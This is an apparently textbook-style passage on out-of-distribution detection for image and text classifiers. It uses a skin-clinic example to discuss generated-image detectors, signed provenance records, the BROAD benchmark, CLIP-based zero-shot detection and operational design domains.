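Detectors of fully generated images can fail badly on edited ones. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025), the detector NPR was 99.9% accurate on images from ProGAN, a GAN from 2017, but only 48% to 50% accurate on three sets of face swaps. FreqNet, a detector that uses frequency patterns, scored 98.9% on ProGAN and 26% on two of the face-swap sets. One possible reason is that most of a face-swapped picture comes from a camera, so the camera's traces outweigh the generator's.

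A single score for the whole image is poorly suited to this problem. If a generated mole covers 2% of a photograph, averaging a local score over the image gives the other 98% nearly all the weight. A detector that scores each region separately would have a better chance of finding the mole. Whoever defines the reference also has to decide which changes are acceptable, since a clinic might allow cropping and brightness correction but not the removal of hair from over a lesion.

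### Classifiers trained on generated images

A clinic might train its classifier on generated images, perhaps because it has few photographs of a rare melanoma. When distribution is defined by image source, the generated images are in-distribution and photographs of patients are OOD, which is the reverse of the usual case.

Suppose a detector's anomaly scores follow N(0,1) on generated training images and N(1,1) on real photographs of the same lesions. A threshold of 1.64 would flag 5% of generated images and 26% of photographs, even if the classifier diagnosed every photograph correctly. Recalibrating on photographs would move the threshold to 2.64 and restore the 5% false-alarm rate, but the detector would then miss more of the images it should reject.

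The training data therefore shouldn't define the reference distribution here. The clinic expects photographs of patients, so it should calibrate and test the system on labelled photographs, as it would with images from a new scanner. If accuracy is much lower on photographs than on generated images, the clinic needs better training data rather than a detector that rejects photographs, since those are the images the system is meant to classify.

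### When origin matters

A picture's origin matters when someone will treat it as evidence that something happened or exists. A court needs to know whether a photographed injury is real, and a newspaper needs to know whether a flood took place. A generated picture of a mole in a medical record could lead to treatment for a lesion the patient doesn't have, even if the classifier labels the picture correctly.

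For many other purposes, an image's origin doesn't matter. A program that sorts pictures by subject should put a generated picture of a dog with the other dog pictures, and a textbook can use a generated diagram of a mole if the caption identifies it as an illustration.

Even where origin matters, a detector's flag is weak evidence that an image was generated if generated images are rare. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 images a clinic receives each year are generated, and its detector flags 90% of generated images and 5% of photographs. It would flag 9 generated images and about 500 photographs, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. The clinic could use the flags to decide which images to check, but not to accuse anyone of fraud.

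### Signed records and pixel detectors

A signed provenance record offers evidence that doesn't depend on how the image looks. The camera computes a long checksum of each picture it takes and signs the checksum with a secret key stored in the device. The recipient recomputes the checksum and uses a matching public key to verify the signature. Anyone who alters the image can compute a new checksum, but they can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. C2PA, an open standard for such records, also lets editing software add signed entries that describe later changes.

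| Image | Signed record | Pixel detector |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph straight from a signing camera | Confirms which device signed it | May raise a false alarm |
| The same photograph after an app removes the record | Gives no information | Still works, but compression may mislead it |
| Generated image with no record | Gives no information | May catch it, depending on the generator |
| Photograph altered after signing | The signature fails, unless a new entry covers the change | May miss a small edit |
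| Signed photograph of a screen showing a generated image | Confirms the device but not the scene | Uncertain |

The last row is a serious limitation. Baek and colleagues made ImageNet-ES by photographing pictures on a screen, and a signing camera would have given each photograph a valid signature. Rephotographing a picture can also affect detectors that analyze pixels. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) warns that tests on clean generator output may not reflect performance on images that have been compressed, screenshotted or rephotographed.

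A signature doesn't show whether the camera invented any details, either. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* describes a proposal to have the camera compute an authentication mask at capture and store it in the file's metadata. The paper's own method goes further and recovers a version of the image from before the generative processing, which a reader could use to check whether the 8 on the number plate was there before the phone sharpened it.

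The skin clinic controls its own dermatoscopes, so it could require a valid signature on every image from them. Photographs that patients send from their phones will often have no signed record, and refusing all photographs without one would turn away many genuine patients. The clinic could instead use a pixel detector to choose which of these photographs to query, and a doctor could examine the patient's skin before any treatment.

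## The same detectors on five kinds of shift: the BROAD benchmark

The skin clinic now has different checks to run for rashes, new dermatoscopes, ink, damaged files and generated images. A single detector that caught all of them would be much easier to manage. In 2023, Guille-Escuret and colleagues built the BROAD benchmark to test whether any existing detector comes close to doing that.

BROAD uses ImageNet-1K photographs as the reference and compares them with 12 OOD datasets of five kinds:

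- New classes: the test sets ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O, and nature photographs from iNaturalist.
- Adversarial changes: ImageNet photographs altered by PGD or AutoAttack, two methods that calculate small pixel changes to make a network give a wrong answer.
- Synthetic images: pictures of the ImageNet classes from two generators, BigGAN and Stable Diffusion.
- Corruptions: blur, noise, snow and increased brightness from ImageNet-C.
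- Multiple labels: photographs that show objects from at least two ImageNet classes.

The researchers tested 17 scores on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), a network that divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them. They trained none of the scores on OOD images, but they used ODIN's default settings, which came from earlier tests on new classes.

### Shifted images or wrong answers

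BROAD scores detectors in two modes. In distribution shift detection, a detector should flag every image from the OOD datasets, whether or not the classifier gets it right. In error detection, the detector only has to separate OOD images that the classifier gets wrong from ordinary photographs that the classifier gets right. BROAD uses error detection for adversarial changes and corruptions, but not for pictures of new classes or of several objects, because these have no single correct label. Guille-Escuret and colleagues also saw no clear reason to use it for synthetic images.

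Error detection in BROAD is easier than failure detection because it leaves out the OOD images that the classifier labels correctly. The ViT correctly labelled 76% of the brightened photographs. A detector that flagged all of them and no ordinary photographs would score 100% in both modes, but it would discard 76 correct answers for every 24 errors it stopped.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that detectors ranked much the same in both modes, and suggest that detectors may not need to sacrifice one goal for the other. The similar rankings are weak evidence for this, since neither mode penalises a detector for flagging a shifted image that the classifier handles correctly.

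They also tested whether the scores could find the ViT's mistakes on ordinary ImageNet photographs. MSP had an AUROC of 89%. A version of the Mahalanobis score that averages distances from all the network's layers reached only 55%, although it had an AUROC of 99% for errors on corrupted photographs. It was probably detecting the corruption rather than the classifier's errors, and ordinary photographs have no added corruption to detect.

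### Why the rankings reverse

The table gives AUROCs for the ViT when detectors have to flag every shifted image. The last row is a combination of eight scores.

| Score | New classes | Adversarial changes | Synthetic images | Corruptions | Multiple labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.56% | 58.45% | 64.78% | 78.62% | 71.93% | 72.87% |
| ViM | 95.76% | 56.85% | 61.01% | 79.79% | 68.45% | 72.37% |
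| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.38% | 74.75% | 68.98% | 83.29% | 63.41% | 77.56% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.17% | 85.64% | 72.45% | 95.55% | 26.06% | 73.77% |
| Ensemble | 94.97% | 82.67% | 78.45% | 92.76% | 73.27% | 84.42% |

ViM does almost seven points better than the all-layer Mahalanobis score on new classes, but almost 16 points worse on corruptions. ViM uses only the end of the network, which mainly represents what the picture shows. The all-layer score also uses earlier layers, which retain more information about sharpness and texture. Its AUROC for detecting blurred photographs was 99.7%, compared with 82.0% for ViM.

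The earliest features alone are not enough, though. Distances computed after the ViT's first block had an AUROC of only 31% on corruptions and 7% on snow, so the useful information must come from later blocks. In the ResNet-50, distances computed after the first block detected noise very well (98%) but not blur (46%).

Adversarial changes can distort any score that relies on confidence. PGD alters a picture in 40 steps, each pushing the network further towards a wrong answer. When the attack targeted the ViT directly, accuracy fell to 0.5%, and MSP and ViM both had AUROCs of about 27%, so they usually rated the altered pictures as more familiar than ordinary photographs. The all-layer score reached an AUROC of 78%. These attacks were designed to fool only the classifier, and Guille-Escuret and colleagues note that attacks designed to fool the detector as well usually go undetected.

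The figures for synthetic images average two very different results. The ViT labelled 86% of the BigGAN pictures correctly, about the same as for real photographs, and ViM was slightly worse than guessing at detecting them (AUROC 47%). On the Stable Diffusion pictures, the ViT's accuracy was 56% and ViM's AUROC was 75%. Some of those pictures may show the wrong thing, because the researchers generated them from class names, and a name like "crane" could produce either a bird or a machine. ViM may therefore have flagged some of them for their unexpected content rather than for being synthetic.

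### Photographs of several objects

For the multiple-label test, Guille-Escuret and colleagues found 17 classes with matching names in ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They then chose the 2,000 COCO photographs in which the second-largest of these classes fills the most space, and called this set CoComageNet.

MSP does fairly well here because two objects compete for the same probability, as melanoma and mole did for the borderline lesion.

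The all-layer Mahalanobis score of 26% is more surprising, since it means that these photographs usually look *more* typical than ordinary ones. One possible reason is that mixing two objects averages out some of their individual variation. Suppose a layer has 100 independent features, each with a variance of 1 around its class average. A photograph of one object is then at a squared distance of about 100 from that average. If a photograph of two objects has features halfway between those of the separate objects, the random variation contributes only 50. The gap between the two class averages contributes a quarter of its own squared length:

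- In an early layer that barely separates the classes, the squared gap might be 40, which gives a total of 60. The photograph looks unusually typical.
- In the last layer, the squared gap might be 400, which gives a total of 150. The photograph looks strange.

This would explain why the last-layer score does better than the all-layer score on the ViT. The explanation fits the ResNet-50 less well, because even the last-layer score was worse than guessing on that model (39%).

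COCO photographs also differ from ImageNet photographs in other ways, so the researchers built a control set of 2,000 COCO photographs that show only one of the 17 classes. On this set, MSP fell from 72% to 53% and the all-layer score rose from 26% to 47%, which suggests that the extra object caused most of both effects. The last-layer score fell only from 63% to 58%, so most of its apparent success came from something other than the extra object.

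The automatic name matching also produced at least one error. It paired COCO's "kite", which is a toy, with an ImageNet class for a bird of prey. A photograph of a toy kite and a backpack would therefore count as showing two familiar classes when it shows only one.

Researchers disagree about whether such photographs should count as OOD. Li and colleagues say the many ImageNet pictures that fit several labels are clearly in-distribution, because they come from the same source as the training data. Guille-Escuret and colleagues object that a classifier that must choose one label cannot be right about a picture of a dog beside a cat. They give the example of a system that looks for dangerous objects and classifies a picture of a knife and a hat as a hat.

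The disagreement is about whether the reference is the ImageNet collection, which includes pictures with several objects, or the set of pictures with exactly one correct label, which excludes them. Anthony and colleagues would probably flag a photograph of a melanoma next to a harmless mole, since no single label fits it. The skin clinic shouldn't accept a single label for both lesions, but it could crop the photograph and classify each lesion separately, which is more useful than refusing the photograph.

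The choice of shifts also affects which detector ranks first. The all-layer Mahalanobis score ranks tenth of the 17 single scores on the ViT when all five kinds of shift are included. Without the multiple-label photographs, its average rises to 85.7% and it ranks first, ahead of the last-layer version at 81.1%.

### An ensemble of scores

Because different scores fail on different shifts, Guille-Escuret and colleagues combined them. Their method treats an image's scores as a short list of numbers and learns which combinations are normal:

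1. They computed the scores for a held-out set of 45,000 ImageNet photographs.
2. Where two scores were highly correlated, they kept the one that was better at finding the classifier's mistakes on ordinary photographs. This left eight scores for each network.
3. They fitted a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of ten normal distributions, to the scores of the photographs that the network classified correctly.
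4. They flagged any image whose combination of scores has a low density under this mixture.

A combination of scores can be unusual even when each score is normal. Suppose two scores each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.6. An image that gets 1.5 on both is fairly ordinary. An image that gets 1.5 on one and −1.5 on the other has a density about 70 times lower, although neither score would trigger an alarm by itself.

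On the ViT, the ensemble averaged 84.42%, compared with 77.56% for the best single score, and it came within three points of the best single score on every kind of shift. The gain was much smaller on the ResNet-50, where an ensemble built from a partly different set of scores averaged 73.87% and the best single score, SHE, averaged 71.93%. The paper's text gives this gain as 4.04 points, but that is the difference from ReAct, which did worse than SHE. Without the multiple-label photographs, the ensemble's lead on the ViT shrinks from 6.9 points to 1.5.

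The ViT's ensemble took about 11.5 times as long as classifying the image alone. A faster ensemble with five scores added 25% to the classification time and still averaged 82.65%.

The ensemble's advantage comes from covering different kinds of shift. On new classes alone, it did worse than the last-layer Mahalanobis score. A test by Li and colleagues is consistent with this. Adding the Mahalanobis score to MSP helped some networks detect textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

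### The same pattern in 2026

More recent detectors show similar reversals. *TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. ViM had an AUROC of 94.3% on standard OOD datasets, such as house numbers and textures, but 37.6% on adversarial changes. The Mahalanobis score reached 92.6% on the standard datasets and 67.9% on adversarial changes. SCOPED, a recent detector based on a diffusion model, did better on adversarial changes (78.7%) than on the standard datasets (47.9%).

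Kozyra and Reinert's own score tries to respond only to changes that affect the model's output. If p(x) is the density of the reference distribution and f(x) is the model's output, the score is

Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x).

The gradient ∇f(x) shows which changes to the input would alter the output most, and ∇log p(x) points towards more typical inputs. The term Δf(x), the sum of the second derivatives of f, makes the score average zero on reference data.

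In one of their experiments, the reference is a standard normal distribution in two dimensions and the correct output is x₂ − x₁. For a model that has learned this rule exactly, Δf is 0 and the score is x₁ − x₂. The points (7, 7) and (7, −7) are equally far from the centre, so they have the same density under the reference. The new score is 0 for the first and 14 for the second, because changing both coordinates by the same amount doesn't change the output. Similarly, moving a handwritten digit sideways hardly changed the score or a classifier's accuracy, while rotating it raised the score and lowered the accuracy.

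A high score doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer, however. A model that has learned the rule exactly is also right at (7, −7).

On ImageNet-1K, a simplified version of the score reached 84.9% on the standard datasets and 77.4% on adversarial changes. Its overall average was the highest, at 79.9% against 76.1% for the Mahalanobis score, but that average gives adversarial changes twice the weight of the standard datasets. With equal weights, its lead over the Mahalanobis score falls from almost four points to one.

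*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhuyan, 2026) combines different networks instead of different scores. The method models the density of the reference images' features in CLIP, DINOv2 and a ResNet-50. For each new image and each network, it computes a p-value, the share of held-out reference images with a density at least as low. It then uses the smallest p-value, so the result comes from the network in which the image's features are most unusual compared with those of the reference images.

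The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the reference. The last row uses only the distance to the nearest training images in DINOv2's features.

| Detector | House numbers | New classes (CIFAR-100) | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.7% | 84.1% | 90.7% |
| DINOv2 | 86.8% | 96.4% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 77.0% | 98.1% |
| All three combined | 95.1% | 94.2% | 96.3% |
| Nearest neighbour, DINOv2 | 97.8% | 97.6% | 86.7% |

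Bhuyan treats DINOv2's 56.9% on corruptions as a blind spot, and it is one if the detector should flag corrupted images. But *OpenOOD v1.5* recommends accepting moderately blurred pictures of familiar objects, and for a system meant to do that, 56.9% is close to ideal.

The combined detector's strength is its consistency, but this didn't carry over to CIFAR-100, a harder reference. There, the detector reached 80.6% on house numbers and 89.2% on CIFAR-10, while nearest-neighbour distance in DINOv2 reached 88.1% and 93.0%.

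Bhuyan also proposes a way to predict which networks will detect corruptions, by blurring some reference images, adding noise and measuring how far their density falls. This ranked the detectors in the same order as their results on corrupted images. But the test set includes blur and noise, so the agreement doesn't show that the method would work for an unfamiliar type of damage.

### Telling the kinds of shift apart

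Even if a detector catches every shift, the clinic still has to decide how to respond to each one. It should send a rash to a dermatologist, retake a blurred photograph and request a damaged file again, but any of the three could produce an anomaly score of 0.97.

In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026, first released in October 2025), Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues try to identify the kind of shift. They show that for almost any score, different shifts can leave its distribution unchanged. Suppose darts land evenly over a board and each dart's score is its distance from the centre. If every dart moves to the left half, or every dart to the right half, without changing its distance from the centre, the scores stay the same. No test based on distance alone could detect either change or distinguish between them.

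Their method, DISC, therefore computes many statistics. A diffusion model trained on the reference images learns to remove noise from them. DISC adds noise to a new image at 10 or 20 levels, uses the model to clean up each version, and compares the images before and after cleaning. The comparisons cover individual pixels, local structure, texture, frequencies and the features of another network. A change in texture may show up at different noise levels from a change of subject, so the list of results can help tell them apart. The dart argument still applies unless the statistics completely determine the image, but with more statistics, fewer shifts look the same.

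Jaziri and colleagues tested the list in two ways. They clustered the images without labels, and they trained a small network on labelled examples of each kind of shift. For comparison, they repeated both tests with the combined scores of ten ordinary detectors.

| Reference | Method | Correct kind, clustering | Correct kind, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ten detectors combined | 23.4% | 33.7% |
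| ImageNet | DISC | 47.8% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ten detectors combined | 49.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | DISC | 51.2% | 71.3% |

DISC did much better on ImageNet but had almost no advantage on CIFAR-10, where the combined scores already identified most shifts. The ImageNet comparison may not be entirely fair, because the researchers shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, far smaller than those a standard ResNet-50 trains on. At that size, MSP did no better than guessing at ordinary detection (50%). If the small images made the ordinary detectors less accurate, the CIFAR-10 results are a better guide to what DISC adds.

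Most of the "kinds" of shift in this experiment are datasets. With ImageNet as the reference, they include handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and ImageNet-C. A trained network could learn to recognise the datasets instead of the causes of the shifts, as Lee and Kang found when they trained classifiers on OOD datasets. The network also needs labelled examples of each kind, so it can't identify a shift that nobody anticipated.

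*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses concepts to explain how a flagged image differs from familiar ones. Its tests cover new classes and covariate shifts, including the camera captures in ImageNet-ES. If the concepts are accurate, an explanation such as "unusual texture" might help a clinician choose what to do without a fixed list of shifts.

### One general detector or several

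The evidence favours using several detectors over any single score, but each added detector raises the number of false alarms. If three independent detectors each flag 5% of ordinary images, together they flag 14%. To keep the total at 5%, each can flag only about 1.7%, which makes it less sensitive to the shift it handles best. If that shift moves a detector's score by two standard deviations, the detector alone, set to flag 5% of ordinary images, catches 64% of the shifted images, while the three together catch about 47%. A detector that doesn't respond to the shift would catch only 5% on its own. Combining the three therefore makes sense only when the clinic doesn't know which shift to expect.

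BROAD probably makes broad detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. All its corruptions are at the highest severity, while many real photographs have only mild blur that a classifier should handle. Li and colleagues also point out in *LAION-C* that models trained on web images have already seen blur. BROAD's generators are old, so its results for synthetic images are weak evidence of how detectors would handle images from current generators. BROAD also weights all five kinds of shift equally, but a clinic might see a thousand blurred photographs for every adversarial one.

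The skin clinic would probably do best to use specific checks for problems it can name and one general detector for the rest. A checksum almost never rejects an intact file, and a list of approved dermatoscopes doesn't reject a photograph because the lesion looks unusual. Such checks use little of the clinic's allowance for false alarms, and they identify the problem. The clinic can then set a more sensitive threshold for the general detector than if it divided the allowance among five statistical scores.

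## Models trained on web-scale data, whose training distribution is unknown

The skin clinic might build its system on a large model that another organisation has trained, such as CLIP, which matches images with text. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images and their captions, and has not published the collection. The clinic therefore can't check whether the collection included rashes, ink marks or images from the second dermatoscope, although one that large probably did.

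If "out-of-distribution" (OOD) means "unlike the training data", nobody outside OpenAI can apply the term to CLIP with confidence. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, argue that this definition is also wrong for such a model, because CLIP can recognise so many things that neither its training data nor its abilities show what belongs to a particular task. They instead define an OOD image as one that belongs to none of the classes the user has supplied as text.

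A class can be new to a list of labels or new to a model's training data. ImageNet-OOD includes pictures of backscratchers, which are not among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. They are outside that list for any model, but they are probably not new to CLIP, which must have trained on captioned photographs of many household objects. A good score on backscratchers suggests that a detector can keep familiar but unwanted subjects out of a system. It is weaker evidence that the detector would catch a disease nobody had photographed when the model was trained.

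### How a list of names becomes the reference

*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* introduced a simple way to detect OOD images with CLIP, called maximum concept matching (MCM):

1. The user lists the class names and puts each one into a sentence, such as "this is a photo of a mole".
2. CLIP converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and converts the image into another list of the same length.
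3. MCM computes the cosine similarity between the image and each sentence, which is higher when their numbers follow a more similar pattern.
4. It applies the softmax function to these similarities and takes the largest result as the score.
5. If the score is below a threshold, MCM flags the image. Otherwise, it assigns the class with the highest similarity.

The method needs no training images for the task, so *NegRefine* (2025) treats CLIP and the class names as inputs to the detector. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this setting, called zero-shot detection, as having no training samples or labels from the target domain.

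Suppose a photograph of a mole has similarities of 0.20 to "melanoma", 0.29 to "mole", 0.21 to "keratosis" and 0.20 to "rash". A photograph of a rash has similarities of 0.22, 0.21, 0.20 and 0.29 to the same names. The table shows the MCM scores for three lists.

| Names on the list | Threshold | Mole photograph | Rash photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, mole, keratosis | 0.345 | 0.352, accepted | 0.337, flagged |
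| Melanoma, mole, keratosis, rash | 0.260 | 0.267, accepted | 0.265, accepted |
| Melanoma, keratosis, rash | 0.345 | 0.336, flagged | 0.351, accepted |

Adding the word "rash" brings the rash into the reference distribution, and deleting the word "mole" puts the mole outside it, even though the model and the photographs stay the same.

The scores are low because CLIP's similarities mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3, so the softmax gives every name a similar share. The lowest possible score is 1/3 with three names and 1/4 with four, so the user has to reset the threshold whenever the number of names changes. Even when the reference consists only of names, the user therefore needs some in-distribution images to set a threshold with a known false-alarm rate.

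The softmax matters more for CLIP than for an ordinary classifier. On ImageNet-OOD, Max-Logit, which omits the softmax, detected new classes slightly better than MSP. With CLIP, scoring images by their largest similarity, without the softmax, raised the average FPR@95 for ImageNet-1K from 43% to 69%. An unfamiliar image can be moderately similar to every class name, and the softmax measures how far the best match stands out from the others.

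### Swapping the lists

The same paper reports an experiment that swaps the reference and OOD images. ImageNet-10 has ten classes, including Swiss mountain dog, horse and container ship. ImageNet-20 has 20 classes chosen to resemble them, including timber wolf, zebra and canoe. With the ImageNet-10 class names as the reference, MCM detected ImageNet-20 images with an AUROC of 98.7% and an FPR@95 of 5%. When the two were swapped, the AUROC was 98.1% and the FPR@95 was 13%. A photograph of a wolf is OOD in the first test and in-distribution in the second, although both tests use the same CLIP model.

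Detection gets harder as the list of class names grows, because an unfamiliar image is more likely to resemble one of them. MCM's AUROC, averaged over four sets of plant, scene and texture images, was 99.8% with the ten class names of ImageNet-10, 94.5% with 100 ImageNet classes and 90.8% with all 1,000.

The wording of the prompts also matters. Averaging five sentences for each class, including "a blurry photo of a" followed by the class name, lowered the FPR@95 of a larger CLIP model on ImageNet-1K from 38% to 35%. The effect can be much bigger in medicine. In *CLASP*, Islam, Panambur and colleagues (2026) tested MCM with UniMedCLIP, a medical relative of CLIP, using normal and pneumonia chest X-rays as the reference. With two prompts, the AUROC for detecting ordinary photographs of unrelated objects was 28%, so the detector usually rated those photographs as more familiar than the reference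 X-rays. With eight prompts, it was 85%. For detecting X-rays that showed other conditions, the AUROC was 54% with either set of prompts.

The same change of prompts raised the AUROC of BioMedCLIP, another medical model, on ordinary photographs only from 56% to 70%. A hospital that defines its reference distribution in words therefore has to test those words with the model it will use.

### When the test classes were in the training data

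Training on a benchmark's "new" classes can raise a detector's score. Li and colleagues plotted the accuracy of 54 image classifiers on ImageNet-1K against the AUROC of MSP on ImageNet-OOD. More accurate classifiers generally detected new classes better, but the AUROC jumped for some of the best models without much change in accuracy. Those models had trained on ImageNet-21K before their final training on ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K, so these models had already trained on the test's supposedly new classes.

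This is good evidence that exposure matters, but it doesn't show how much. Li and colleagues compared existing models, and ImageNet-21K also contains thousands of other classes, which may have improved the features. A cleaner experiment would be to train one network on all of ImageNet-21K and another on the same dataset without the 637 ImageNet-OOD classes.

Removing the overlapping images from the test set is easier but often less useful. It lowers ordinary accuracy by the share of test images the model has seen, multiplied by how much more accurate the model is on those images than on the rest. Suppose a model has seen 10% of a test set and is right about 95% of those images and 80% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 81.5%, and removing the overlap lowers it by 1.5 points. But a model trained on all of ImageNet-21K has seen every image in ImageNet-OOD, so removing the overlap would leave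 nothing to test. Deleting exact copies from a web collection removes too little, since it leaves other photographs of the same things.

Whether overlap between the training and test data is a problem depends on the use. If the skin clinic wants to keep rashes out of a mole classifier, having trained on thousands of rashes is an advantage, and the test should reflect it. The overlap is misleading only if the clinic uses the result to estimate performance on conditions the model has never encountered. To estimate that, outsiders who can't inspect the training data need pictures of things that appeared after the model was trained.

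### How well CLIP and DINOv2 detect new classes

In 2024, *OpenOOD v1.5* compared CLIP and DINOv2 with a network trained only on ImageNet-1K, using vision transformers of the same size for all three. The researchers defined CLIP's reference distribution with class names. DINOv2 can't match images with names, so they defined its reference distribution by training a linear classifier on its features with ImageNet's labelled images.

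CLIP was much better than the ImageNet network at detecting far-OOD images, but the results on near-OOD images were inconclusive. DINOv2 was better than the ImageNet network at detecting both kinds, and was also more accurate on ordinary photographs. The comparison used only MSP and Max-Logit because most other detectors at the time didn't work with class names alone. *OpenOOD v1.5* therefore warns against drawing firm conclusions about CLIP.

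Li and colleagues found that even with features from the largest DINOv2, a web-trained model, their oracle had more than 5% error on ImageNet-OOD. Standard detectors did far worse, though they improved with larger models. At the threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet photographs, MSP accepted 77% of the new-class images with a ResNet-50 and 56% with the largest DINOv2. Max-Logit accepted 80% with the ResNet-50 and 45% with the largest DINOv2.

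Training on the task's own images can help or hurt out-of-distribution detection, depending on the score. In the MCM experiments, a linear classifier trained on the larger CLIP's features raised ImageNet-1K accuracy from 73% to 84%. With this classifier, the average AUROC was 85.7% for MSP and 93.5% for Energy, compared with 91.5% for MCM without this training.

### Images that CLIP handles badly

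The definition of OOD for CLIP need not mention its training data, as Miyai and colleagues argue, but those data still affect how well a detector works. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that most tests of CLIP-based detectors use everyday photographs of objects, which CLIP already classifies well. They also tested satellite images and close-ups of textures. A ResNet-18 trained on the satellite images classified 99.8% of them correctly, while CLIP, given only the class names, classified 70.1% correctly. On textures, the figures were 79.5% and 55.8%.

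Their own method, COOkeD, averages the class probabilities from CLIP with class names, a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features, and a separate network trained on the task. It flags an image when the averaged probabilities are spread over many classes. The table gives AUROCs for MCM and COOkeD with the same version of CLIP.

| Classes in the reference | MCM, near-OOD | MCM, far-OOD | COOkeD, near-OOD | COOkeD, far-OOD |
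|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 kinds of satellite image | 71.9% | 86.8% | 92.5% | 99.3% |
| 23 kinds of texture | 61.8% | 86.9% | 79.4% | 97.9% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 84.6% | 96.9% | 89.1% | 97.7% |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 68.9% | 91.3% | 76.3% | 93.5% |

COOkeD's largest gain, more than 20 points, is on satellite images close to the listed classes. Labelled images seem to show what each listed class looks like from above, which the class names don't.

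NegLabel, another CLIP-based method, adds words very different from the listed names, so that an unfamiliar image can match one of the added words instead. This helped on ImageNet but reduced the near-OOD AUROC to 65.9% on satellite images and 55.0% on textures. A word very different from every listed texture is unlikely to describe another texture, which may be why the method doesn't help there.

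Class names help when the style of an image changes, because "dog" describes a painting of a dog as well as a photograph of one. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues added the corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the full-spectrum test to ImageNet-1K, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell by 20 points and CLIP's by 8.

### Changes that the names don't mention

A detector that compares images only with class names has no basis for flagging a slide from a new scanner, because the slide still fits the description "tumour tissue". Islam and colleagues tested this with microscope slides of tissue. They used one group of slides as the reference and seven other groups as near-OOD images, which differed in how laboratories captured them and in the types of cell they showed. With UniMedCLIP, MCM had an AUROC of 47%, slightly worse than guessing. The slides all belonged to a single class, described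 by ten synonymous prompts, so the softmax only compared ten ways of saying the same thing.

Scores based on reference images did much better. A Mahalanobis score fitted to 1,815 unlabelled slides from the reference group reached 80%. The researchers' method, CLASP, reached 88%. It collects an image's similarities to each prompt at several layers of the network, combines them with visual features and measures the Mahalanobis distance from the reference slides. But a threshold that caught 95% of the OOD slides would also have flagged about 31% of the familiar ones. With BioMedCLIP, CLASP (71%) was slightly worse than the simpler Mahalanobis score (73%).

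A reference made of images doesn't specify which differences from it matter, as the chest X-rays show. CLASP detected children's X-rays with an AUROC of 99.9%, but X-rays showing conditions other than pneumonia with an AUROC of only 65%. A hospital that treats only adults might want both kinds flagged. At a hospital that also treats children, CLASP would raise a false alarm for almost every child and still miss most X-rays showing the other conditions.

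CLASP also achieved an AUROC of nearly 100% when separating brain scans with tumours from healthy ones. The healthy scans came from one public collection and the tumour scans from another, so the result can't show whether CLASP detected the tumours or differences between the collections.

### A language model and two sources of text

The same ambiguity arises with text. Multi-NLI is a dataset of sentence pairs from many genres, including fiction and transcripts of conversations. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" contradicts "The man is asleep".

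Li and colleagues tested whether four scores could detect text from SNLI, using a version of the pretrained language model BART that had been trained on Multi-NLI. SNLI has the same task and three labels as Multi-NLI, but its sentences come from image captions. With thresholds set to accept 95% of Multi-NLI pairs, the scores accepted between 95.0% and 95.7% of SNLI pairs, so they barely distinguished the two sources.

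Li and colleagues count this as a failure, with OOD examples "consistently misclassified" as in-distribution. That is correct if the reference is the set of genres in Multi-NLI, which does not include captions like SNLI's. That reference suits someone who wants to know when the source of the text has changed, perhaps to recheck the model's accuracy. If the reference is the task and its labels, SNLI is in-distribution and the threshold should accept 95% of it. For failure detection, the right response to each example depends on whether BART answers it correctly.

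Their other test, QNLI, is better described as out-of-distribution. The task is to decide whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question, which BART's three labels were not designed for. The detectors still missed most of these question-sentence pairs, accepting 83% to 88% of them according to the paper's table and more than 92% according to its text.

Li and colleagues write that the definition of OOD is "ultimately user-defined", and this is especially clear for a general chat model. Such a model has no fixed list of labels, and its training text may cover almost any subject, but its operator can still define which inputs a particular service should receive. If the skin clinic uses a chat model to book appointments, a question about income tax is out-of-distribution for the booking service, even if the model can answer it correctly.

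## Writing down the expected distribution for a deployed system

One sentence may be enough to define the inputs for a booking service. Car and aircraft makers must show that a system is safe under particular conditions, so they state those conditions in much more detail, as an operational design domain. The skin clinic can use a similar method.

### Four combinations of domain and training data

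The domain is a decision about where a system should work, while the training data are whatever its developers managed to collect. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but it may appear in so few training images that the model never learns it. Suppose also that regulators have approved the car only for daytime driving, although its developers trained the detector on night-time pictures as well. An input can then fall into any of four groups:

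| | Well covered by the training images | Poorly covered by the training images |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | A European speed-limit sign by day | A rare European sign by day |
| Outside the domain | A European speed-limit sign at night | A Chinese sign |

The speed-limit sign by day should cause few problems, although good coverage doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Hodge and colleagues note that developers who choose the training settings with the best overall score may get a model that has not learned a particular sign. The rare sign needs caution now and more training images later, as does the wet runway in the earlier example from Dario and colleagues.

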